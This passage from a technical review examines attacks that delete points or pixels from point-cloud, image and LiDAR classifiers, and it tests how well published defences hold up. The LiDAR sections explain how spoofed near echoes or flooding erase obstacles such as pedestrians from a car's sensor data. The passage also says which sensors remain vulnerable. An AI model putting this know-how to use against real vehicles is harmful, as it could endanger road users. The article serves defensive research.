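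Zheng and colleagues also tried removing, round by round, the points that supplied the most maxima. This lowered PointNet's accuracy to 58.1% on ModelNet40 and 80.0% on 3D-MNIST. It did less damage than their own method, presumably because some maxima have little influence on the answer. But it did far more damage than removing the whole critical subset at once, as in *Learning to Sample*, probably because each round removes the points that took over from those removed earlier.

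The removed points tend to form clusters that cover a meaningful part of the object, such as the base of a lamp, and Zheng and colleagues note that people also mistake some of the remaining clouds for other objects. Deleting strokes from the eight caused the same problem by turning it into a five. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often people make this mistake, so the 44.3% includes an unknown number of clouds that no classifier could get right.

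Removing the points with the lowest scores instead raised PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 91.4%. A working system can't clean up noisy scans this way because it doesn't have the correct label, which is needed to calculate the loss and therefore the scores.

### Attacks without access to the network

Computing the gradient requires full access to the network. In *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues (2022) asked how much an attacker could do with the point cloud alone. They computed 14 geometric features for every point, such as its distance from the centre and from the average of its neighbours. They then fitted a linear formula that uses these features to predict the scores given by Zheng and colleagues' method.

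The table shows error rates with 200 points removed, including clouds that the network would have misclassified anyway. PointConv, a network that adapts image-style convolution to point clouds, was not used to fit the formula.

| Network | Random | Geometry only | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 14% | 38% | 67% |
| PointNet++ | 11% | 26% | 38% |
| DGCNN | 11% | 35% | 43% |
| PointConv | 12% | 30% | 36% |

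For three of the four networks, geometry alone accounts for more than half of the extra damage. Points chosen for one network transferred less well to the others. When the 100 points that mattered most to PointNet were removed, its error rate was 40%, while the other three networks had error rates of only 16 to 18%. Part of the weakness therefore lies in the objects, whose tips, edges and legs distinguish them from other objects. An ordinary fault that removed such parts could do much more harm than random deletion.

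### Why filters cannot restore missing points

Many defences for point clouds clean the input before classification. Most were designed for attacks that shift or add points, which tend to leave stray points off the object's surface. Random resampling keeps a random subset of the points, in the hope of dropping the harmful ones. Statistical outlier removal calculates each point's average distance to its nearest neighbours and discards the point if that distance is unusually large for the cloud.

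Neither defence can replace a missing point, and both remove more points. Outlier removal can widen the hole left by an attack. Suppose twelve points lie one unit apart around a ring, and an attacker removes points 2, 3, 5 and 6. Point 4 is now three units from each of its two nearest neighbours, measured along the ring, while the average distance to the two nearest neighbours across the whole cloud is about 1.4. With a common setting (two neighbours and a cut-off 1.1 standard deviations above the mean), the filter discards any point whose average distance to those neighbours exceeds about 2.1. It deletes point 4, the only point left between points 1 and 7.

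Reconstruction defences add points. *DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) first removes outliers, then uses a second network to make the cloud denser. In its usual form, *IF-Defense* (2020) also starts by removing outliers. It then estimates the object's surface with a network trained on clean shapes, and moves the points until they fit that surface and are evenly spread. In an example by Naderi and Bajić with 200 points deleted, outlier removal left a sparse cloud, DUP-Net produced a much denser one, and IF-Defense produced a smooth, even one.

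Adding points between those that remain in a scan doesn't necessarily restore a missing part. If an attacker has removed a lamp's entire base, the result is a denser lamp without a base. Zhou and colleagues report that their best defence eliminated 83.8% of an attack on PointNet that shifted points, but only 9.0% of one that dropped 200 points.

Naderi and colleagues tested all four defences on PointConv after removing 100 points with full access to the network:

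| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, 100 chosen points removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 78.0% |
| Random resampling | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| Outlier removal | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| DUP-Net | 78.7% | 63.8% |
| IF-Defense | 87.7% | 84.4% |

Three of the four defenses made the attack more harmful. The fourth, IF-Defense, recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, perhaps because a network that has learned the shapes of whole objects can sometimes fill in missing surface.

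### What a benchmark's average hides

In *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023), Ji, Wang and colleagues compared defences on eight networks and eleven attacks, using ModelNet40. Nine of the attacks shift points, one adds them, and one, called Drop, removes 200 using Zheng and colleagues' method. The setting is black-box, so the attacker doesn't know the target network's parameters or its defence. The attacker trains a separate PointNet and uses it to choose the points, hoping the choice also harms the target. This makes Drop weaker, and an undefended PointNet kept 59.6% accuracy, compared with 44.3% in the original tests.

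Ji and colleagues also propose *hybrid training*, in which the network learns from a mixture of scans with added, removed and shifted points. The table gives the accuracy under Drop alone for four of the networks. The last column shows the results when hybrid training is combined with outlier removal and a surface-reconstruction network.

| Network | No defence | Outlier removal | IF-Defense | Hybrid training | Combined |
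|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 59.6% | 57.9% | 65.2% | 77.6% | 80.8% |
| PointNet++ | 71.5% | 66.3% | 73.0% | 85.7% | 83.1% |
| DGCNN | 73.1% | 66.9% | 71.5% | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| PointConv | 76.5% | 72.1% | 73.9% | 86.5% | 83.8% |

Outlier removal shows why Drop needs to be considered separately from other attacks. It raised average accuracy across all attacks and networks from 67.1% to 75.2%, but under Drop it lowered accuracy on all eight networks, from an average of 70.7% to 67.2%. The combined defence had the best overall average, at 83.5%, but on three of the four networks in the table it did worse under Drop than hybrid training alone, probably because its outlier filter removed points that the network still needed.

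IF-Defense helped two of these networks and slightly hurt the other two, including PointConv, which it had helped considerably in Naderi and colleagues' test. That test removed 100 points instead of 200, and a surface with a smaller hole is easier to reconstruct. The two studies also used different networks to choose which points to remove, so the size of the hole may not fully explain the difference.

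Hybrid training did best, but its training examples included clouds with 300 points removed by the same method that Drop uses, more than were removed in the test. The result supports training on chosen deletions, and hybrid training did not reduce accuracy on complete clouds for these four networks. But the result is little evidence about whether robustness to one kind of attack carries over to another. Against one point-shifting attack that was not part of its training, PointNet with hybrid training reached only 50.3% accuracy, about five percentage points better than with no defence.

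The hybrid results for the other four networks are less reliable. In two of the attack columns, they match the IF-Defense results to the second decimal place on all four networks, which suggests a copying error.

The black-box setting also favours defences that an informed attacker could get around. The attacks in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) defeated DUP-Net every time by computing gradients through both its point-adding network and the classifier. They moved points rather than deleting them, but the same gradients could be used to choose which points to delete.

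### Does training on shifted points help?

Alonso, Li and Li (2026) tested this more directly in *Beyond Defenses*. They trained five networks: PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and the newer CurveNet and PointMLP. Each was trained once in the ordinary way and once with adversarial training, in which PGD shifts the points within an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 without deleting any. They also tested their own method, MAPR, which gives the network extra information about the surface's local shape and trains it to make consistent predictions when the cloud is slightly rotated or jittered. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40, averaged over the five networks.

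| Defence | No attack | Points shifted (ℓ∞ PGD) | 100 chosen points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 21.0% | 88.9% |
| Outlier removal | 89.0% | 51.8% | 86.9% |
| Training on shifted points | 90.9% | 38.4% | 89.9% |
| MAPR | 90.7% | 54.0% | 88.6% |

Training on shifted points raised accuracy by 17 percentage points against shifts and by one percentage point against deletion. Nearly half of the gain against deletion also appears without an attack, so it partly reflects a slightly better classifier. MAPR raised accuracy even more against shifts, but four of the five networks did slightly worse with it under deletion. Outlier removal again helped against shifts and lowered accuracy under deletion on all five networks. It did the same on ScanObjectNN, a dataset of scanned real objects.

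Based on the geometry, training on shifted points should help little with deleted ones. If deleting a point is like sliding it to the centre, then deleting one that lies 0.5 from the centre is like a shift ten times larger than the largest allowed in training.

However, the deletion test was too mild to show whether defences help. Alonso and colleagues removed 100 points from clouds of 2,048, which is less than 5%, whereas Zheng and colleagues removed almost 20% in their main test. Even undefended networks lost only 1.6 percentage points of accuracy on average, so a defence had little to recover. A harsher test might reveal a benefit or a cost.

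### Newer networks

PointNet lost only 2.1 points in the 2026 test, so the denser cloud and smaller deletion explain most of the difference from 2018. The newer CurveNet and PointMLP lost less, at 1.0 and 0.8 points, but these small losses don't mean that newer designs have solved the problem.

There is more evidence on transformers, which split a cloud into patches and use a mechanism called attention to weigh the patches against each other. In *Target-Guided Adversarial Point Cloud Transformer Towards Recognition Against Real-world Corruptions*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared several networks on ModelNet-C, a damaged version of the ModelNet40 test set. It includes random deletion of scattered points and of whole clusters, each at five levels of severity. The table shows accuracy averaged over those levels. APCT is Wang and colleagues' own transformer, and PointGPT is one from 2023.

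| Network | Scattered points removed | Clusters removed |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.6% | 77.8% |
| PointNet++ | 84.1% | 62.7% |
| DGCNN | 75.2% | 79.3% |
| PointGPT | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| APCT | 88.4% | 82.4% |

The transformers' advantage over PointNet is small, and PointGPT does slightly worse than PointNet when scattered points are missing. Some networks are more sensitive than others to whether the missing points are clustered or scattered. PointNet++ lost far more accuracy to missing clusters than to scattered points. DGCNN held up best in Zheng and colleagues' tests, where the deleted points were deliberately chosen, but here it is the weakest when scattered points are missing. DGCNN builds its features from links between nearest neighbours, and thinning a cloud changes which points those are. A network's ranking under one kind of deletion is therefore a poor guide to its ranking under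 another.

APCT uses a form of deletion training that targets the patches the network relies on most. At each stage, it counts how often each patch supplies one of the highest feature values, and it is more likely to hide patches with high counts from the attention mechanism. The network then has to learn from the rest of the object as well. On an error index covering all seven kinds of damage in ModelNet-C, this method scored 72.2, compared with 74.5 for hiding patches at random (lower is better).

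Wang and colleagues also tested APCT against targeted deletion. With 200 points removed, it scored 76.8%, compared with 69.5% for an undefended model. They don't name the undefended model's architecture, so some of the gain may come from APCT's use of a transformer rather than from its training. Even so, like the work on hybrid training, the result suggests that training on targeted deletion helps.

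The evidence is thinner for state-space models, a still newer family that processes the point cloud as a sequence. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) includes one, PointMamba, alongside PointNet, DGCNN and a transformer, but it compares attacks under fixed perturbation budgets of 0.18 and 0.45. Alonso and colleagues' results suggest that robustness to such bounded changes would be a poor guide to how PointMamba copes when chosen points are removed.

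## Removing detail or pixels from images

A photograph has a fixed grid, so every deleted pixel must be replaced with some value, whereas a point cloud can simply shrink. An image can also lose information while keeping every pixel, as when a camera compresses it to save space.

### How AdvDrop coarsens an image

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *AdvDrop*, turned image compression into an attack. It follows the same steps as the JPEG format:

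1. Split the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a block's 64 values as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from the block's overall brightness to its finest texture.
3. Divide each coefficient by a step size from a table, round the result to a whole number, and multiply by the step size again.
4. Reverse the transform to get pixels back.

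Only the rounding loses information. With a step size of 10, coefficients of 47, 12 and −4 become 50, 10 and 0. JPEG's step sizes suit human eyes, which barely notice the loss of fine texture, whereas AdvDrop tunes them to raise a network's error. Every step size starts at 1. The attack uses the gradient to find which step sizes to change, moves them by one, and repeats this up to a fixed cap. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so AdvDrop replaces it with a smooth curve that gradually steepens into a staircase. The attack succeeded 97% of the time with this curve and 5% of the time with plain rounding.

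Duan and colleagues used AdvDrop to attack ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs it had classified correctly. The attack changed the network's classification of 98.6% of them with a cap of 20 and all of them with a cap of 100. Removing detail without a search did much less harm, so, as with point clouds, the choice of what to remove matters more than the amount. Cutting the colour depth to four bits left accuracy at 93.5%, and removing the high-frequency coefficients left it at 86.5%, even though AdvDrop removes mostly high-frequency detail.

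AdvDrop leaves a value at every pixel, so it isn't deletion in the strict sense, and there is no mask that a system could recover. Rounding a coefficient to zero is deletion with zero fill, but it deletes a pattern, which slightly changes all 64 pixels in the block. Other coefficients only move to a nearby value, and some grow, as the 47 did.

The change is also much smaller than that from a typical missing pixel. *AdvAD* (2025) reran the attack on Swin-B, a vision transformer, and measured a largest change of 0.063 of the full range, or about 16 grey levels. That is twice the common ℓ∞ budget of eight levels, but the ℓ2 size was 3.4, compared with 7.9 for a PGD attack that stayed within the budget. Forcing the network to give one particular wrong answer takes a larger overall change. For such attacks on ResNet-50, *PGD-Imp* (2024) reports a similar largest change but an ℓ2 size of 18.5.

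### Are defences weaker against lost detail?

Duan and colleagues claim that existing defences work less well against AdvDrop than against added perturbations. They made altered images to fool an ordinary ResNet-50, then tested them against a ResNet-50 with adversarial training and four defences that filter, compress or otherwise simplify the image before classification. The table gives the attacks' success rates, with a range for the four simplifying defences. FGSM is a one-step version of PGD, while DeepFool and C&W look for very small changes just large enough to cause an error.

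| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Four image-processing defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (ℓ∞) | 100.0% | 41.6% | 62.5–90.7% |
| FGSM (ℓ∞) | 91.9% | 42.6% | 49.6–91.8% |
| PGD (ℓ2) | 100.0% | 43.0% | 27.6–90.3% |
| DeepFool (ℓ2) | 99.0% | 43.0% | 12.6–89.7% |
| C&W (ℓ2) | 84.3% | 43.0% | 12.6–88.8% |
| AdvDrop | 100.0% | 44.5% | 80.0–95.7% |

The results for the image-processing defences partly support the claim. AdvDrop had the highest success rate against each of the four, by 4 to 18 percentage points. These defences discard fine detail to try to remove the attacker's additions with it. If the attacker has already removed detail, discarding more can't bring it back, just as outlier filters can't restore missing points. But the comparison favours AdvDrop, which ran at its loosest setting, while the ℓ∞ attacks could change each value by only four grey levels. In *AdvAD*'s later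 test against three methods that clean the image, AdvDrop's average success rate was still the highest, but only narrowly, at 39% compared with 22 to 37% for three other attacks that are hard to see.

The evidence on adversarial training is much weaker. AdvDrop beats the next best attack by 1.5 percentage points, or 30 images out of 2,000. All the attacks have nearly the same success rate, even though they differ greatly in kind and strength. A likely reason is that the trained model would have misclassified many of the images counted as successes without any attack.

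Duan and colleagues don't report that model's error on clean images, but they took the model from a public library whose accuracy figures are available. In *Robustness (Python Library)*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) report that the two versions trained against ℓ∞ attacks misclassify 38% and 52% of clean ImageNet validation images, depending on the training budget. Their figure for the version trained against ℓ2 attacks works out at 42%. It isn't clear which version Duan and colleagues used.

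The 2,000 images were easier than average, because an ordinary ResNet-50 had classified them all correctly. The library's ordinary ResNet-50 is right on 76.1% of the validation set. If each trained model were right only on images within that 76.1%, which is the most favourable case, its error on those images would be about 18% or 37% for the two ℓ∞ versions and 24% for the ℓ2 version. Ordinary mistakes could therefore account for between two-fifths and more than four-fifths of AdvDrop's 44.5%.

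This depends on how Duan and colleagues counted. Their formula counts a success when the predictions for the clean and altered images differ. If both predictions came from the trained model, its ordinary mistakes would not count. But then the altered images must have changed more than 40% of its answers, which seems too many for a transferred attack. In *AdvAD*'s tests, AdvDrop images made for ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary networks only 16 to 23% of the time.

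In one test, *AdvAD* also reports the error on clean images alongside the error under attack. The defence takes a vote over 100 noisy copies of each image, and the attacker has access only to the underlying network. With the least noise, the error rose from 17.3% on clean images to 25.2% under AdvDrop. With the most noise, it rose from 46.8% to 48.7%. Without the clean figures, AdvDrop would look much stronger in the second case, though it added only about two points there, compared with about eight in the first.

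A fairer test computes the attack directly on the defended model. *AdvAD* did this for four networks with adversarial training, and AdvDrop succeeded on 94% of images for Inception-v3, 72% for ResNet-50, 37% for ConvNeXt-B and 31% for Swin-B. *AdvAD*'s own attack, which adds changes of at most eight grey levels, succeeded more often on all four, at 99%, 79%, 63% and 60% respectively. These rates may include images the networks would have misclassified without an attack, but those would count equally for both attacks. Adversarial training therefore doesn't seem particularly weak against lost detail. This is less surprising given how small AdvDrop's changes are, and it is little evidence about missing pixels.

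### Missing pixels and patches

Convolutional networks slide small filters across the whole image, so they need a value for every pixel. Vision transformers divide the image into square patches and can leave out any that are missing. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) points out that blacking out or blurring a region can bias a convolutional network, which may associate the fill pattern with a particular answer. Vision transformers can avoid this by leaving out the patch, but only if the system can identify which patch is missing.

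Some image classifiers tolerate missing pixels far better than others. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) divided each ImageNet photograph into 196 patches and removed some of them. With half of the image gone, ResNet-50 classified 0.1% of photographs correctly, while DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, classified 70% correctly.

Replacing scattered pixels can do similar damage when the fill values are extreme. *HOLE* (2025) set a random 10% of pixels to black or white in images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 10.0%, no better than guessing among the ten categories. The transformer ViT-B/16 fell from 96.0% to 62.0%, but stayed above 89% under every other kind of noise tested.

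Convolution alone can't explain these collapses. In *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) trained a convolutional ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 images with random pixels removed. It reached 83.0% accuracy with 90% of the pixel values missing, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary network on complete images. Scattered missing pixels are easier to handle than missing patches because each one usually has similar neighbours that survive. Even so, a network trained on incomplete images can tolerate far more missing pixels than one trained only on complete images.

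Recent work suggests that training also affects how well larger models cope with missing pixels. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) found that transformers kept an advantage over convolutional networks when something hid part of a vehicle. At high levels of occlusion, training on images with hidden parts helped more than generic changes to the training images. *TdAttenMix* (2025) trained DeiT-S on mixtures of two images, which improved its accuracy at every level of patch removal. For traffic signs, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trains on images covered with pairs of masks.

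It also matters which patches disappear. DINOv2 trains transformers without labels, and these transformers summarise an image in a "class token". Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CODI* that this token draws mainly on a few distinctive patches, such as an animal's eyes or mouth, which can be enough to name the object. An attacker could remove these patches first, as with PointNet's critical points.

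Robustness to random removal may not carry over to other kinds of removal. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) tested transformers that start with few layers and gain more during training. They hid parts of images either at random or according to what the parts showed. For one family of models, trained to reconstruct hidden patches, the best growing method improved classification under both kinds of removal. For DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, they report an improvement only when the content determined what was hidden.

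Removing the foreground is harsher than removing patches at random, but it still isn't a worst case, because a particular network may depend on something other than the foreground patches that matter to a person looking at the picture.

### A few pixels changed without limit

The closest worst-case tests replace pixels rather than delete them. An attacker picks a small number of pixels and gives them any colour. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested such attacks on networks trained in several ways. The table shows the networks' accuracy under its attack.

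| Images | Training | Pixels changed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5 of 1,024 | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 10 of 1,024 | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ attacks (five networks) | 20 of 1,024 | 3.1–8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Few-pixel attacks (two networks) | 20 of 1,024 | 34.8% and 58.0% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 of 50,176 | 3.3% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ attacks (three ResNets) | 50 of 50,176 | 4.0–7.7% |
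| ImageNet | ℓ∞ attacks (XCiT transformer) | 50 of 50,176 | 26.4% |

ℓ∞ training does help somewhat on CIFAR-10, where attackers need roughly four times as many pixels to do the same damage. That still leaves the networks nearly useless once 2% of the pixels change. On ImageNet, the benefit is harder to see. With only 20 pixels changed, the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 17.2% accuracy and two ℓ∞-trained versions kept 20.3% and 16.9%. The trained networks also start with lower accuracy on clean images, so they lose a smaller share of their correct answers than these figures suggest. XCiT did much better, but without an ordinarily trained XCiT for comparison, it's impossible to tell how much of this comes from the architecture.

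Training on few-pixel attacks helps far more than ℓ∞ training. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) found a similar benefit on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image categories. A network trained on attacks that changed 60 pixels kept 41.6% accuracy when an attacker changed ten. Smoothing the loss during training raised this to 52.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 67.0% to 64.3%.

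Few-pixel attacks are harder to compute than ℓ∞ attacks because the gradient describes only small changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the gradient's prediction for changing one more pixel with the actual effect, using images that already had a few pixels altered. On nine networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28. The paper's attack therefore uses the gradient to suggest which pixels to swap, but keeps a swap only if it brings the network closer to an error. On the stronger of the two networks trained on few-pixel attacks, this reduced accuracy to 58.0%, compared with 80.5% for the better of two attacks that relied on the gradient.

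The attack behind these results sets each colour channel of a changed pixel to its minimum or maximum, which gives eight possible colours. Deletion with black fill allows only black, so deleting the same number of pixels would probably do less harm. The low accuracies in the table are therefore not estimates of the effect of dead camera pixels, but they show that ℓ∞ training gives little protection once a few values can change by a large amount.

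### Does training on missing pixels help against perturbations?

Hosseini and colleagues studied transfer in the opposite direction, training on deletions and testing on added perturbations. During training, they removed a random share of each image, from none to all. They removed each colour value separately, so a pixel could lose its red value and keep its green and blue. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so their zero fill was mid-grey rather than black.

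The defence also removes values at test time, using a new random mask that the attacker doesn't know. To attack it, Hosseini and colleagues ran PGD with a gradient averaged over ten random masks. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could change 3% of the pixels (ℓ0), make a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1, or change every value by up to eight grey levels (ℓ∞). They also tested the defence on a set of German traffic signs. The defence improved accuracy under all three kinds of attack. Dropping more pixels improved it further but lowered accuracy on clean images.

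The ℓ0 results were the strongest. Hosseini and colleagues averaged the network's output over ten masks and rejected images when the output was too uncertain. At high drop rates, accuracy under attack was then about the same as on clean images.

Much of this protection may come from dropping pixels at test time rather than from what the network learned. The ℓ0 tests used the same trained network at every drop rate, so differences in training can't explain the gain from dropping more pixels. Removing 90% of the values also removes about 90% of the attacker's changes. Training helps by letting the network classify what remains. A sensor system trained with deletions but run on complete data would not get the same benefit.

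The attack may also have been too weak. Ten masks give only a rough estimate of the average gradient, and the ℓ0 attack relied on gradients that the 2026 results show are poor guides to large pixel changes. Hosseini and colleagues note that adaptive attacks had broken several earlier defences. Their experiment alone can't establish that the gains would survive a stronger attack, particularly in the ℓ0 case.

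*Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) randomly suppresses a network's responses to image regions that carry little information, to make it rely less on texture. On CIFAR-10, this helped an ordinary network against small ℓ∞ attacks but failed against larger ones. Combined with adversarial training, it added about one percentage point of accuracy against attacks that change each pixel value by up to eight grey levels, the usual limit.

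## Hiding obstacles from a car's LiDAR

The attacks on point clouds and images described so far edit data after a sensor has recorded it. On a road, an attacker would have to make measurements disappear while outside the car. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker can do this to a car's LiDAR.

### How a false echo removes a real one

A LiDAR fires short laser pulses in many directions and times their reflections to measure the distance to whatever they hit. The receiver cannot reliably tell its own reflected light from similar light sent by someone else. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the sensor accepts this false signal because both kinds of light arrive through the same physical channel.

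The removal attack exploits two features of these systems. First, one laser pulse can produce several echoes, for example from a window and from the wall behind it, and most spinning LiDARs keep only the strongest by default. Second, the sensor and the car's software discard points closer than a minimum distance, because these readings are often inaccurate or come from rain or the car's own roof. The attacker sends strong false echoes that seem to come from right beside the sensor. The LiDAR keeps the false echo instead of the real one, and the software then discards the false echo as too near. The obstacle detector therefore receives a well-formed scan without the obstacle.

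Cao and colleagues worked mainly with the Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning LiDAR with 16 lasers. Its default minimum distance is 90 cm in Apollo and 40 cm in Autoware, two open-source driving systems. Setting these limits to zero would not stop the attack, because the sensor has a built-in limit of 40 cm.

Zheng and colleagues' digital attack moved points to the centre of the cloud as a stand-in for deleting them. Here the points actually move along their beams towards the sensor and are then discarded. Point clouds usually have no special value to mark an object as too close to measure, so the discarded points leave only a gap.

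### From the bench to a moving car

In bench tests, Cao and colleagues could reliably remove every point in a sector 45° wide, or about 3,600 points per scan. A much narrower sector, 4 to 6° wide, was enough to hide a traffic cone two to four metres away. Outdoors, the attack weakened as distance increased to 10 metres, the farthest they tested, and it removed fewer points by day than at night.

Researchers tested obstacle detectors by deleting points from recorded street scans instead of using a laser. They chose 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles that a detector normally recognises with high confidence. Erasing an obstacle completely meant deleting a sector of 8° for pedestrians and 24° for vehicles, but two of the three detectors failed with much smaller sectors. Apollo's confidence fell below its detection threshold at 3° for pedestrians and 15° for vehicles. PointPillars, a widely used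 neural network, fell below its threshold at 2° and 6°. Autoware detects obstacles as clusters of nearby points, which vanished only at 8° and 23°.

A camera might detect obstacles that are missing from the LiDAR data, so the researchers also tested three models that combine the two. The table shows the share of obstacles detected as the removed sector widens.

| Model | Pedestrians: no attack | 4° | 8° | Vehicles: no attack | 15° | 24° |
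|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 73% | 4% | 4% | 72% | 8% | 6% |
| AVOD | 80% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 6% | 8% |
| Autoware fusion | 63% | 4% | 0% | 44% | 1% | 0% |

Cao and colleagues summarise the damage to detection as a fall of 43 to 76%. These figures are percentage points, measured when the attack had removed only part of the obstacle. The lower figure comes from averaging over stricter and looser definitions of a correct detection.

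The camera still had a clear view in these tests, but the models gave too little weight to its data. Autoware confirms an obstacle only if the camera and LiDAR detections overlap by at least half, so it can't confirm one that only the camera detects. Frustum-ConvNet starts from regions detected in the camera image, but it needs LiDAR points to locate the obstacle in 3D. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, describes how removing points leads to a collision and lists LiDAR's dominance in the fusion as one condition.

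In a driving simulator, Apollo accelerated towards a stationary car or pedestrian at up to 32 km/h. It could hit the obstacle even when the attack hid the obstacle for only 40% of the journey. A car moving at speed v and braking at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. That is about 10 metres at 32 km/h if the car slows by 4 m/s every second, so it cannot stop in time if the obstacle reappears any closer. The simulated attack removed every point in its sector, which the attack did not always do in the physical tests.

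In the last test, a real car drove at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone from five metres away. The attack had a 92.7% success rate at removing at least 90% of the cone's points, and 83.6% at removing all of them. This shows that an attacker can keep aim on a moving sensor, but only at walking pace and short range.

### Why hardening the detector does not help

Adversarial training within a norm budget prepares a detector for points that have moved slightly. A point on a pedestrian 10 metres away has to move more than nine metres to fall below the VLP-16's built-in minimum distance, and it is then removed from the input. If the attack empties a whole sector, the point cloud is the same whether the sector contains a pedestrian or clear road, so no training can teach the detector to tell them apart.

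When an attack leaves some of a car's points in place, a detector's training can affect whether it still recognises the car, though training that helps with this may make the detector easier to fool in other ways. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, compared versions of PointPillars trained on five collections of driving data. The versions trained on nuScenes and Lyft could recognise a car from as few as ten points, and they resisted removal better than those trained on Waymo's data or by Apollo. But they were also more easily fooled by fake cars. In simulated attacks with imprecisely placed points, fake cars fooled the nuScenes version 100% of the time and the Lyft version 90%, compared with 16% for the Waymo version and 10% for Apollo's.

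### Why two earlier defences failed

Cao and colleagues tested their attack against CARLO, a defence from *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. CARLO is designed to catch fake obstacles. It checks whether each detected object's distance and the way the object blocks laser beams are plausible, and discards objects that look fake. It cannot check an obstacle that has been fully removed, so the attack succeeded every time.

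CARLO also made partial removal slightly easier. To hide a pedestrian from PointPillars, an attacker had to remove points across an average sector of 3.34° without CARLO but only 2.7° with it, because CARLO sometimes classified a real pedestrian's remaining points as fake. Outlier filters did similar harm to object scans with missing points.

The other defence, by Hau, Demetriou and Lupu, uses LiDAR shadows, the areas without points behind objects that block the beams. Their method finds these shadows and searches in front of them for points that the detector failed to recognise as an object. It suits attacks that shift an object's points but leave them in the scan, such as the one in *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021). When Cao and colleagues removed the points entirely, the method found nothing in front of the shadow and missed all 80 attacks.

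### Two checks that find the gap

Cao and colleagues' first proposal still uses shadows but no longer requires any points in front of them. It calculates which shadows the recognised obstacles should cast and raises an alarm if more than about 15 cubic metres of shadow remains unexplained. In a test on 80 attacked scans and 80 normal ones, it missed seven attacks and raised 14 false alarms (a true positive rate of 91.2% and a true negative rate of 82.5%). With a LiDAR that completes ten scans a second, that would mean almost two false alarms every second. The method also requires a lot of geometric computation, which limits its use in a moving car.

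Their other, simpler check sorts all the points by horizontal angle and raises an alarm if any gap exceeds 1°. On more than 7,480 normal street scans, the true negative rate was 99.98%, or about one false alarm every eight minutes at ten scans a second. It caught all 3,000 simulated attacks, which removed sectors of 1 to 22°. It also made no mistakes on 686 recordings from the real VLP-16, 611 of which were taken under attack. Each scan took about 8 milliseconds to check.

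Both checks detect a deletion by recovering part of the mask. The gap check gives the direction and width of the missing sector, and the shadow check gives a region that no recognised obstacle explains. The car can then treat that area as unknown instead of empty. For example, it could slow down or accept a camera detection there without waiting for the LiDAR to confirm it. Cao and colleagues tested only the alarms, so it is still unknown how much such responses would help.

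The gap check works only if the attack empties the sector completely. A few stray points at the right angles would hide the gap, and later attacks leave many.

### Randomised and coded pulses

In the 2022 attack, the attacker must know when the sensor will fire, because the false echo has to arrive at the right moment to appear nearby. Newer LiDARs make this difficult. Some randomly vary the time between pulses, and others send pulses in pairs and accept only echoes with the expected spacing. Manufacturers added these features mainly to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other.

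Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues studied nine LiDARs and found that the original attack worked on none of the newer models they tested. One of these, the Hesai XT32, also lacks the nonzero minimum range that the attack relies on. Newer sensors still hinder attacks that need precise timing. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which injects false points to confuse a vehicle about its own position, assumes a known scan pattern and notes that newer sensors may limit the attack.

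Stopping the receiver from accepting outside light proved harder. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues also flooded the sensor with pulses without matching its timing. The false echoes displace the real ones and scatter the points to random distances, which destroys the obstacle's shape. The table shows how many points each attack removed within the affected sector. The last column gives the number of collisions in ten simulated drives at 40 km/h, in which the flooding began 20 metres from a stationary car.

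| LiDAR | Pulses | Near echoes | Flooding | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | Regular | 96.9% | 78.1% | 10 |
| VLP-32c | Regular | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10 |
| Helios | Random timing | Not possible | 24.8% | 10 |
| Horizon | Random timing | Not possible | 79.9% | Not tested |
| XT32 | Coded pairs | Not possible | 2.1% | 0 |

The Helios figure looks low because this sensor also scans far above and below the road. Near the centre of its view, where obstacles appear, flooding removed about as many points as it did on the other sensors. Random timing therefore stops the original attack but not flooding, while coded pulses seemed to stop both.

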